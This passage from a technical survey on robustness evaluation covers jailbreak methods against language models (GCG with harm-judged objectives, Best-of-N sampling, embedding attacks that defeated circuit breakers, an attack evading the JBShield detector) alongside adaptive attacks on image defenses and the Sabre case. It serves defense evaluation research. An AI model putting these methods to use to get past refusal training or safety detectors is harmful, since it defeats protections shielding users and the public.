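The loss is a problem too. A classifier's loss measures what the attacker wants to achieve, but no such formula exists for harm. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, explain that scoring a long response directly would mean generating it token by token and passing gradients back through every step. Attackers usually pick a fixed opening $y_0$ in which the model agrees to help, and look for an input $\tilde{x}$ that makes this opening likely:

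$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; P(y_0 \mid \tilde{x})$$

Attackers who use GCG try to make a model begin its answer with a chosen opening, hoping that a model that starts to comply will carry on, but often it doesn't. In an example from Geisler and colleagues, GCG got the probability of the chosen opening above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B. The model then used that opening but finished the answer harmlessly, so the attack failed even though it had nearly achieved its mathematical goal.

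Geisler and colleagues replaced the goal with

$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})}\left[R(y)\right]$$

where $R(y)$ is a judge model's score for how harmful the response $y$ is. Their attack samples responses as it goes along, making the more harmful ones likelier and the others less likely. They kept GCG's search width, number of steps and suffix length, and tested both versions on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests:

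| Model | GCG with a fixed opening | GCG with judged harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

The same judge guided the new attack and scored the results, so some of the gain could come from fooling the judge. But there was also a gain, though usually a smaller one, when the team adapted a version of PGD and guided it with a different judge. In another experiment, random swaps with the new goal beat standard GCG by a large margin, which suggests that choosing the right goal mattered more than having a gradient.

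Even choosing a better opening can change the result. *AdvPrefix* (2024) reports 14.1% success on Llama-3-8B with the usual opening and 79.5% with a more suitable one. An evaluator who stopped at the first figure would have thought the model fairly robust. The problem also occurs outside GCG. *ECHO* (2026) ran one search with different scoring rules for the same running time. The rule that rewarded an affirmative opening led to about a third of the harmfulness score reached with a rule based on the whole response.

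Adapting an attack's goal to a defense doesn't guarantee a strong attack either. JBShield is a detector that looks for two patterns in a model's internal activity, and its designers reported 0% success for GCG-based attacks on Llama-3-8B, even after modifying the attack's goal to evade the detector. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found that their own straightforward variants also failed to get past it consistently. They then designed an attack to both weaken the model's internal refusal signal and keep the detector's toxicity score low. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations of the defense, and 53.4% in the best case.

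### The five warning signs applied to text

On an image classifier with usable gradients, the five checks come out as expected. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports 76.31% accuracy after one step of PGD and 43.65% after 20. Accuracy was 59.17% under a black-box attack, and 100 random changes to each image that had survived PGD produced no misclassifications. Raising the limit on the size of the changes from 8/255 to 64/255 reduced accuracy from 43.65% to 0%, and accuracy was also 0% with no effective limit. The same checks can give quite different results on text, even when the model has only ordinary refusal training.

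GCG's loss does not improve steadily, and *AmpleGCG* (2024) found that it is a poor guide to which candidates jailbreak the model. An early candidate may work when the last one doesn't, so an attack with fewer steps can beat one with more even when no defense is responsible. Evaluators can count a request as broken if any candidate from the run works, but then success cannot fall as the run gets longer, however bad the attack is, and comparing short and long runs no longer detects anything.

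Comparing black-box with white-box attacks loses most of its diagnostic value with language models. An attacker with the weights can still do anything a black-box attacker can, but evaluators compare particular attacks. With images, PGD could stand in for the best white-box attacker because it found adversarial examples better than any person could. No gradient attack on text is that good. Rando and colleagues report that people still outperform automated methods at finding the worst inputs.

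Automated searches that use no gradients can also beat GCG. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on a refusal-trained Mistral-7B with no further defense. AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts without gradients, succeeded 93.4% of the time and GCG 88.7%. On Llama-3-8B, GCG did better, succeeding 44.5% of the time compared with 3.7% for AutoDAN. Since either kind of attack can do better on a model without an added defense, a gradient-free attack beating GCG on a defended model does not show that the defense obfuscates gradients.

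Most attacks on text don't limit how much the attacker can change, so by this check, every attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time would be faulty. An attacker who can change a picture without limit is certain to succeed, but this isn't true of text. A model that answers every message with the same refusal can't be jailbroken, and a model that never learned how to make a weapon can't explain how. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time may therefore be weak, or it may have found every jailbreak there is.

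*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that keeps sending randomly altered versions of a request until one works. It needs no weights or gradients, and its success rate is high with enough samples. Because this kind of random guessing works against ordinary language models, its success where the gradient attack GCG fails is not evidence of a special defense.

**A larger budget.** This check survives if the evaluator replaces the size of the change with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

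$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

When $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% in a hundred attempts and 99% in five hundred. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the average over many requests rises more slowly. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* fitted this average with a power law, $-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$, where ASR is the attack success rate. The right-hand side shrinks toward zero as $N$ grows, so the predicted rate approaches 100%. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the data follow a clean power law, though not that the rate rises, so predicting the result of ten thousand attempts from a thousand is risky.

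If success stays flat as the number of attempts grows, something may be wrong with the attack. For example, the attempts may all be the same. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that if neither the prompt nor the model's answer varies, a thousand attempts amount to one. It recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts, and got between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main experiments. Similarly, success should rise when the attacker may write more adversarial tokens, but it can also do so when the attack is very weak.

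### Testing the attack on a known weakness

A laboratory that tests water for lead first checks its equipment on a sample that contains lead. Evaluators can use the same kind of check, called a positive control, by first running an attack on a model known to have an adversarial input. If the attack doesn't find one, its failure on the real target is no evidence of robustness.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, built such a control for image defenses by planting adversarial examples in the defended network. Call $f^*$ all of the network except its last layer. For a test picture $x$ and a limit $\epsilon$, they draw two groups of random pictures:

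$$\mathcal{X}_i = \{\hat{x} : d(x, \hat{x}) < \xi\epsilon\}, \qquad \mathcal{X}_b = \{\hat{x} : d(x, \hat{x}) = \epsilon\}$$

With $\xi$ between 0 and 1, the pictures in $\mathcal{X}_i$, which include $x$ itself, lie well inside the limit, and those in $\mathcal{X}_b$ lie exactly on it. The team then trains a new last layer $g$ to give the inner pictures one label and the boundary pictures another. If $g$ separates them perfectly, every picture in $\mathcal{X}_b$ is an adversarial example for the new classifier $g(f^*(x))$. The original attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for this classifier for at least 95% of test pictures. The team also tests random guessing with about the same number of tries to check whether the task was too easy.

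Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, all since broken by stronger attacks. Eleven of the evaluations failed. For one defense that nobody had broken yet, the original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time because a bug let parts of the network keep changing during the attack. With the bug fixed and 75 steps of PGD instead of 20, the attack found the planted example every time, and the defense's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

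*Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) argued that its method did not obfuscate gradients, because iterative attacks beat one-step attacks and white-box attacks beat black-box ones. The defense therefore seemed to pass some of the older checks, but its evaluation failed the planted-example test. Zimmermann and colleagues measured the defended model's accuracy at 32.32% under the original kind of attack and 0.71% under a stronger one.

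Passing the test does not prove that an evaluation is sound. In one of the two evaluations that passed, the attack pushed the classifier away from the label it had predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not detect this flaw because its modified classifier always starts out right. For the other evaluation, the test was too easy, since random guessing found the planted examples more than 75% of the time.

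In 2023 Carlini and colleagues applied the idea to text. They first tried two existing attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on chat models, letting each change up to 30 tokens to make the model produce a toxic phrase. When the attacker's tokens came before the user's question, ARCA succeeded 6% of the time and GBDA 0% against Vicuna, which had training against harmful output. Against LLaMA, a chat model without such training, the rates were 2% and 1%, so the low rates on Vicuna are not evidence that its training made it robust. When the tokens came after the question, ARCA reached 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, so the training may have made some difference there.

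To find out whether the attacks were at fault, the team built cases with known solutions on GPT-2, an older and smaller model. After the word "Barack", GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama", but certain text placed earlier makes it produce a closing bracket instead. The researchers searched for such exceptions by brute force, trying up to a million token sequences for each case, and made the rarest output they found the attack's target. Each attack then had to find any input that produced this output. They also repeated the test with more tokens than the known solution needed:

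| Tokens the attack may use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

A strong attack would score 100%, because every case has a solution. Success rises with the token budget, as it should, but even with ten times the tokens, ARCA misses more than two-thirds of the cases.

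The targets in this test are harmless, so an attack that passes might still fail to get dangerous help from a refusal-trained model. An attack's failure on the test is more informative, because GPT-2 should be easier to attack than a refusal-trained model. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better attacks on text would succeed. The GCG attack appeared the next month, and Geisler and colleagues later measured an 86% success rate for it on a newer version of Vicuna.

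### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are a defense that Zou and colleagues designed to disrupt the activity inside a model that produces harmful answers. Refusal training teaches a model which answers to give, but a jailbreak that bypasses the refusal can still elicit the harmful answer. Zou and colleagues argued that the internal activity is the same whichever attack triggers it, so the defense would not need to anticipate particular attacks.

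Training starts from two copies of a model. One stays frozen, and the other gets a small set of trainable weights. Let $r(x)$ be the frozen copy's internal activations on a text $x$, and $r'(x)$ those of the copy in training. With harmful texts $x_s$ and ordinary texts $x_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\left(0, \cos(r(x_s), r'(x_s))\right) + c_r \left\| r(x_r) - r'(x_r) \right\|_2$$

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to their original direction. The second keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with the two weighted equally. If the model later begins a harmful answer, its activations turn away from their original direction, and the text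 tends to become incoherent or turn into a refusal.

Zou and colleagues reported large drops in attack success, while scores on general ability tests fell by less than 1%. Their results include PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer:

| Attack | Mistral-7B | With circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers |
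|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

An embedding attack skips the token table and feeds numbers the attacker chooses directly into the model. It can follow gradients in small steps, as PGD does, and here it had no limit on how far it could change those numbers. Success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% are suspiciously low for such an attack. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) started from this anomaly in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, but conceded that knowledge about unlimited attacks from other fields might not fully apply to language models.

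In the table, GCG did better than PAIR on both original models but worse on both defended ones. A black-box attack beating a gradient attack means little on text, but it is more interesting when it happens only after circuit breakers are added. They may have protected the models especially well against GCG's strange suffixes, or they may have interfered with GCG's search.

Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the embedding attack, without tuning any of them. Two of them together raised its success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3. The first replaced the original optimizer, which was very sensitive to its step size. The second started the attack from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of identical letters. From the letters, the model had produced the target opening and then kept repeating the letter, so the attack had reached its goal without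 getting a harmful answer.

The last change was to generate responses throughout the attack, 20 for each request, and count the request as broken if any of them was harmful. Success rose to 100% on both models. Part of the increase comes from giving the attacker more chances, which also gives the judge more chances to call a harmless response harmful. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 responses by hand and found one that the judge had wrongly called harmful, but other responses to the same request were in fact harmful. Among 20 responses that the judge had called harmless, they found three that were harmful.

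The weak attack had succeeded 92.1% and 80.4% of the time on the original models, so a positive control on those models would probably not have exposed it. The defense changed how well the attack worked, which is why Zimmermann and colleagues plant their adversarial examples in the defended network. A control for language models would also have to plant its examples in the defended model.

### What an attack on embeddings refutes

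Chat users can't send embeddings because the service accepts only text. Zou and colleagues themselves called embedding access "an unrealistically strong threat model", and Schwinn and Geisler say much the same about proprietary models. An attack can't disprove a robustness claim if it falls outside the claim's threat model, so the importance of the 100% result depends on what Zou and colleagues claimed.

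The circuit breakers paper reported figures for embedding attacks and listed these among the attacks that the defense resists. The new result directly refutes that claim, because it uses the same models and the same kind of access. It also undermines the paper's explanation of why the defense works. According to the paper, circuit breakers remove a model's ability to produce harmful outputs, but a model that produces them when given the right embeddings still has that ability.

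The improved attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so it cannot distinguish a model that resists typed jailbreaks from one that doesn't. A harmful answer may be reachable from some embedding but not from any sequence of tokens. The result does show that the original evaluation used a poor attack where a strong one was easy to build. That is a reason to doubt its GCG figures too, since good attacks on text are harder to build.

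The distinction between embeddings and ordinary inputs is also less sharp for models that accept pictures, because the model converts a picture into embeddings and an attacker can adjust the pixels in small steps. Carlini and colleagues attacked four such systems with PGD on pictures and succeeded every time. Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers against the same kind of attack and reported that the defense cut compliance by 84%. But their attack aimed for an affirmative opening, so it may have missed harmful answers for the same reason that GCG does.

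Evidence from language models came later. Geisler and colleagues tested the gradient attack GCG against the defended Llama-3. When the attack tried to make the model begin its reply with fixed words, it succeeded on 2% of requests, close to the 2.5% that Zou and colleagues had reported. When it instead optimized for replies judged harmful, it succeeded on 23%. The paper's abstract gives 50%, but that figure covers only requests on which the attack had already broken the original model, and the attack used that model's harmful answers as targets. Nasr and colleagues have since reached 100% on HarmBench with prompts written by a second language model, without using gradients from the defended one.

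## Adaptive attacks on image defenses and the guidelines that followed

By 2020, most researchers who proposed an image defense knew about obfuscated gradients and tried to break their own work before publishing it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defenses and broke all of them.

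### What makes an attack adaptive

An adaptive attack is one that someone builds after a defense is fixed, using knowledge of how it works, to disprove its robustness claim. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, treat this as a search. Let $c$ be the defended classifier, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of all possible attacks, and $a(x, c)$ the altered picture that attack $a$ makes from picture $x$ within the allowed limit. Over $n$ test pictures, the evaluator looks for the attack that causes the most errors:

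$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\{\, i : c(a(x_i, c)) \neq y_i \,\}\Big|$$

An adaptive attacker studies the defense before choosing an attack, whereas a standard attack is fixed in advance. White-box access alone doesn't make an attack adaptive. PGD, for example, computes gradients from the defended network, but its loss, step size and number of steps stay the same for every defense unless someone changes them.

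A strong attack is not necessarily adaptive. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers have tuned even the best attacks only on existing defenses, so these attacks may well fail on a new one. Sometimes a weaker attack does better. Yao and colleagues tested a defense that includes a detector, and a fairly weak version of PGD got past the detector because the wrong answers this attack caused were not overconfident.

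An attack is adaptive if it is designed for the defense being tested. Being recent or having broken a similar defense is not enough. Athalye and colleagues' use of EOT against random resizing in 2018 was adaptive, but a researcher who runs the same attack unchanged on a new randomized defense is using a standard attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that this was a common mistake.

Carlini and colleagues see no reason to study attackers who don't know that a defense exists. Carlini and Wagner included such attackers in a 2017 paper only to show that some detectors failed even against them, and they later asked other researchers not to cite the paper to justify such tests.

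### The 2019 checklist

The guidelines include a long checklist for evaluating defenses. Carlini and colleagues put each item on it because it would have exposed the flaw in several evaluations that had already failed. Some items repeat the warning signs from 2018, such as one-step attacks beating iterative ones. These are the main others:

| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| State what the attacker wants, knows and can do | Otherwise nobody can disprove the claim, or anybody can |
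| Attack the whole defense, with a loss suited to it | A standard attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist |
| Report accuracy on unaltered inputs | A defense that causes many ordinary errors, or rejects many harmless inputs, may be useless |
| Double the number of attack steps | If the attack then succeeds more often, it had not finished |
| Use attacks of different kinds, including some without gradients | Near-copies of one attack tend to fail together |
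| Try adversarial examples made on a similar, undefended model | The attacker then doesn't need the defended model's gradients |
| Fix a randomized defense to one random choice | If the attack still fails, the attack is probably faulty |
| Remove the protective parts and attack what is left | If the model still looks robust, some other part is blocking the attack |
| Try any new attack on models known to be weak | It is easy to design an attack that never works |
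| Don't test only with the attack used in training | The model may have learned to resist that attack alone |
| Release the code and the trained model | Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding defenses than attacking them |

Limiting the number of steps is hard to justify in a threat model, because few real attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting success picture by picture. Suppose one attack breaks pictures 1 to 30 out of 100, and another breaks pictures 21 to 50. Each attack alone leaves 70% accuracy, but an attacker can use both, which leaves 50%.

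"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" warns that the items on its checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could satisfy all of them, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses known at the time, did not. The first item is a warning not to follow the checklist mindlessly. A list of past mistakes cannot cover a defense that makes attacks fail in a new way, so the evaluator still has to work out why an attack failed.

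### Thirteen defenses

Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that each illustrated a different idea and had passed peer review at one of three major machine-learning conferences. They say almost all the papers included adaptive attacks, but they describe two with none and a third with no explicit one. For each defense, they wrote down why the original evaluation might have missed something, tested these guesses, and reported failed attempts along with the final attack. They needed no new techniques. All but one of the teams behind the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply to the first message.

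The paper draws seven themes from this work, numbered T0 to T6. The general one, T0, is to keep attacks simple. An attacker should start with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and add complexity only if that fails, because the causes of failure are easier to find in a simple attack. The attacks that broke the thirteen defenses were consistently simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defenses.

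T1 is to attack the whole defense. One defense compressed each picture before classifying it, to protect against attackers who change a few pixels by any amount. Its designers made adversarial examples for the classifier alone and showed that compression repaired them. They reported over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits with 55 changed pixels, although changing 25 can be enough to make people see a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues ran a standard attack through the compression and the classifier together. It needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

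If a defense has many parts, an attacker should look for the one or two that matter (T2). One generative classifier combined three networks, a score with four terms, random sampling and a detector. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms varied much between labels, and attacking that term alone brought accuracy below 5%. The CIFAR-10 version first used a standard network to extract each picture's features. The researchers changed a picture until its features matched those of a picture with another label, which fooled the classifier and the detector every time.

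T3 is to change the attack's goal when another is easier to reach. One defense assigned each label a target point and returned the label whose point was closest to the network's output. The standard loss worked badly because the highest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing all scores by a constant cut accuracy from 24% to 18%, which suggested the attack was weak, since rescaling should not help an attack that already works. Tramèr and colleagues then pushed the output directly toward the target point of each wrong label, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

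Even with a suitable loss, an attack needs a good search (T5). The original evaluation of one defense, an ensemble of networks trained to disagree with one another, reported 48.4% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.01. It used several attacks, but three were nearly identical and ran for only ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%. Accuracy then fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per picture. More steps no longer helped, so Tramèr and colleagues switched to an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified picture and moves back toward the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it on the remaining pictures reduced it to 0%. An evaluator who had stopped earlier would have overstated the defense's robustness.

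### When the loss measures the wrong thing

T4 concerns the attack's loss function. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a higher loss always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can find the highest loss and still fail. This problem is different from obfuscated gradients, which make the highest loss hard to find.

Consider a defense in which three networks vote on the label. The attacker might try to lower the average probability that the networks give to the correct label. Suppose there are two labels, and that the limit allows only these two altered pictures (the numbers are invented):

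| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.35 | Correct |
| Picture B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.65 | Wrong |

Picture A has the lower average, so a perfect search would choose it and fail, even though picture B fools the vote. Tramèr and colleagues knew about this problem when they attacked EMPIR, a defense of this kind, but they tried the average first because it was simple, and it reduced accuracy to 1.5%. An attack with an inconsistent loss can therefore break a defense, but the evaluator learns very little if the attack fails.

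In *The Odds are Odd*, a defense from 2019, the inconsistency made a real difference. Its detector adds random noise $\eta$ to a picture and checks how the classifier's scores change. Let $z(x)_i$ be the score for label $i$, and $y$ the label that the classifier predicts. For every other label $i$, the detector computes

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[z(x+\eta)_i - z(x+\eta)_y\right]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

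and flags the picture if the sum is too large. The term $s_1$ is large if noise often changes the prediction to $i$, and $s_2$ is large if the classifier is very confident without noise.

The defense catches standard attacks in one of two ways. PGD makes the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong label, which makes $s_2$ abnormally large. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change stops just across the boundary between two labels, where a little noise can reverse the result, so $s_1$ is large. The designers had also combined PGD with EOT, which lowered $s_1$ but left $s_2$ too high. Raising the loss further in such an attack makes its pictures easier to detect.

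Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary picture $x_t$ with a different label and minimized

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

so that the altered picture $x'$ would get the same scores as an ordinary one. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the pictures, or 10% when it used ten kinds of noise. With EOT applied to this new loss, it caught none. The designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%. EOT had been the right tool for the randomness, but it needed a different loss. The fixed opening that GCG aims for on language models is inconsistent in the same sense.

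### k-winners-take-all

Most defenses with obfuscated gradients got them by accident. The designers of k-winners-take-all made gradients useless on purpose and hoped that this would make the network robust. Their defense keeps only the $k$ largest values in each layer:

$$\phi_k(\mathbf{y})_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } \mathbf{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

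If $k$ is 1 and a layer computes (0.90, 0.89, 0.20), it passes on (0.90, 0, 0). When a tiny change to the picture raises the second value to 0.91, the layer passes on (0, 0.91, 0), and everything computed from it changes too. The strongest version kept the top 10% of values in each layer. On CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, the designers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack, and 50.0% with adversarial training added.

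When they read the paper, Tramèr and colleagues doubted its assumption that gradient attacks are always stronger than black-box ones. The designers had tried only one kind of black-box attack, which made adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network. They called this the strongest black-box attack, but it is often weak because two networks of the same design can differ a lot internally after training. They hadn't tried any attack that repeatedly queries the defended network itself. Their gradient attacks also took only 20 to 40 steps, with no repeats.

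Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD with 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down without improving reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then moved away from an original picture in a random direction and plotted the gap between the correct label's score and the next highest. Even for changes of at most 0.1%, the gap stayed almost flat, jumped to a new level, and stayed flat again. A gradient describes only the level where it is computed, not the jumps.

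This suggested comparing losses at points further apart. On a staircase, the ground underfoot is level, but someone who compares the height a few steps ahead with the height a few steps behind can tell which way is up. To do this for a picture, the attacker draws random changes $\delta_j$ with a typical size $\sigma$ and estimates

$$g(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \delta_j\left[L(x+\delta_j) - L(x-\delta_j)\right]$$

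If adding $\delta_j$ gives a higher loss than subtracting it, the sum moves toward $\delta_j$. The method uses no gradients from the network. (The formula printed in the paper contains gradients instead of losses, but this appears to be a slip, because the text describes estimating gradients from differences in the loss.)

Tramèr and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 8/255, the largest change allowed, and used 20,000 altered copies at each of 100 steps, or two million per picture. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the plain network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

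Athalye and colleagues had tested adversarial training without k-winners-take-all on another network, where it kept 47% accuracy at this limit. Adding the defense had therefore ruined the adversarial training, because the attack used in training was too weak. Thermometer encoding had weakened adversarial training for the same reason. T6 is to use a strong adaptive attack for training as well as testing.

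### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. But a program might still be able to choose among strategies, and a year later Yao and colleagues built one, Adaptive AutoAttack, from techniques experts had used in earlier adaptive attacks.

The program first tries to make the defended network easier to attack. It tests removing a layer or applying BPDA to one, with either the identity function or a small network trained to imitate the layer. It then searches over attack algorithms, their settings and their loss functions. To save time, it tries 64 combinations on 100 pictures, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of pictures and repeats. After finding the best attack, it looks for a second one that works on the pictures the first one failed on, and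 then for a third.

Yao and colleagues compared it on 24 defenses with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks whose makers fixed them in advance. On ten defenses, the program broke between 3.0% and 50.8% more of the test pictures. On the rest it did about as well, usually in less time. For three defenses, the results can also be compared with attacks that experts designed by hand:

| Defense | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Under Adaptive AutoAttack | Under the expert's attack |
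|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (a detector) | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with a detector (Stutz and colleagues) | 77.64% | 39.54%, or 26.87% with eight attacks in a row | 31.6% |

Yao and colleagues ran the program on k-winners-take-all without the method that had broken that defense, and the program found another attack nearly as good. In the third case, the program did better than the experts when it was allowed eight attacks.

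But the program can also miss a weakness. On an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network at the smaller limit of 4/255, it left 63.56% accuracy in the usual time, only slightly below the 64.91% that AutoAttack left. When Yao and colleagues allowed 30 seconds per picture for each attack, accuracy fell to 17.70%, but the attack took 38 hours to run. They say the program automates only part of an expert's work, because it can't use a technique that nobody has added to its options.

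Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models can break a defense from start to finish. Their benchmark contains 51 defense implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones that Carlini and a colleague had written as exercises for a Google self-study course. An agent, a language model that can run code and edit files, receives the defense's code and 1,000 pictures to alter. It succeeds if the defended model's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals. This is much easier than matching expert attacks, which reduce accuracy to near zero.

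The agent had to get the defense running, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step, and then build an iterative attack. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the defenses in real code. (The paper gives both six and nine as the number broken out of 51, which would be 12% or 18%.) With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke more of the defenses in real code, 11 of 51, but fewer of the exercises, 13 of 24.

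Many of these failures had little to do with designing attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defenses running in a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version lacked. Other failures were more relevant to whether adaptive attacks can be automated. The agent never found a way around gradients that pointed in a useless direction. In one case, it replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient that just summed the pixel values.

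Results improved within months. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the defenses in real code, and a combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents also designed general attack algorithms for language models, mostly by recombining parts of existing methods, and that these algorithms beat more than 30 earlier ones. The claim from 2020 was too strong. Programs can choose and combine known techniques, sometimes better than experts, but there is less evidence that they can invent a new technique when a defense requires one.

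### Sabre

By 2024, the guidelines were five years old and programs for stronger testing were freely available. That year the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top computer security conferences, accepted Sabre, a defense that filters noise out of a picture before classifying it. Its designers claimed it was three times as robust as the best earlier defense. They reported that the strongest attacks on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, down from 29%.

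Some of the figures in the paper were impossible or nearly so. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and screenshots of the paper and asked what looked wrong. GPT-4 flagged an accuracy of about 93% at a perturbation limit of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture solid gray. It also flagged that accuracy on a set of speech recordings rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. Carlini checked both points and found them correct.

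The cause was one line of the evaluation code, which wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA, a technique for getting around obfuscated gradients. The filter was differentiable, so an attacker could have used its gradient directly, but BPDA replaced that gradient with a much worse approximation. When Carlini removed BPDA, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. On handwritten digits it fell below 5%, and to 0% after he also raised the number of attack steps from 7 to 100.

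The designers accepted this result and changed the defense. Carlini broke the new version, and the same thing happened twice more:

| Version | Why the attack had failed | What Carlini changed | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA hid a useful gradient | Removed BPDA | 0% |
| First revision | A new rounding step had a gradient pointing the wrong way | Added BPDA | 0% |
| Second revision | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skipped the rounding while computing the attack | 0% |
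| Third revision | Unclear, but PGD raised accuracy to 100% | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% |

For the first revision, Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 network himself because the designers had not supplied one. On handwritten digits, this revision rounded every pixel to black or white, and his attack succeeded 21% of the time. In a 2017 paper, the same rounding without the rest of Sabre had limited attacks to a 13% success rate.

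Sabre's comparisons with other defenses were also misleading. According to the guidelines, researchers should report an earlier defense's accuracy under the strongest known attack. Sabre's designers compared it with ME-Net, one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues had broken, without mentioning the break, although they told Carlini they knew about it. They also reported about 30% accuracy for adversarial training on handwritten digits, where the correct figure is around 90%. They replied that they had trained with a 7-step attack instead of the usual 40-step one.

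They also defended the result at a limit of 0.5, saying that an attack might not find the gray picture even though it exists. But a robustness claim covers that picture whether or not an attack finds it. They said gradient-free attacks lay outside their threat model, which assumed an attacker with access to gradients. Carlini answered that such an attacker can always ignore the gradients.

The paper had described Sabre as robust to adaptive attacks. Sabre's designers explained that they had used "adaptive" to mean choosing the most successful of several existing attacks for each input, and that they had left testing against attacks designed specifically for Sabre to future work. Carlini replied that if resisting a fixed set of attacks were enough to count as robust, hundreds of published defenses would already qualify.

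## Adaptive attacks on language model defenses

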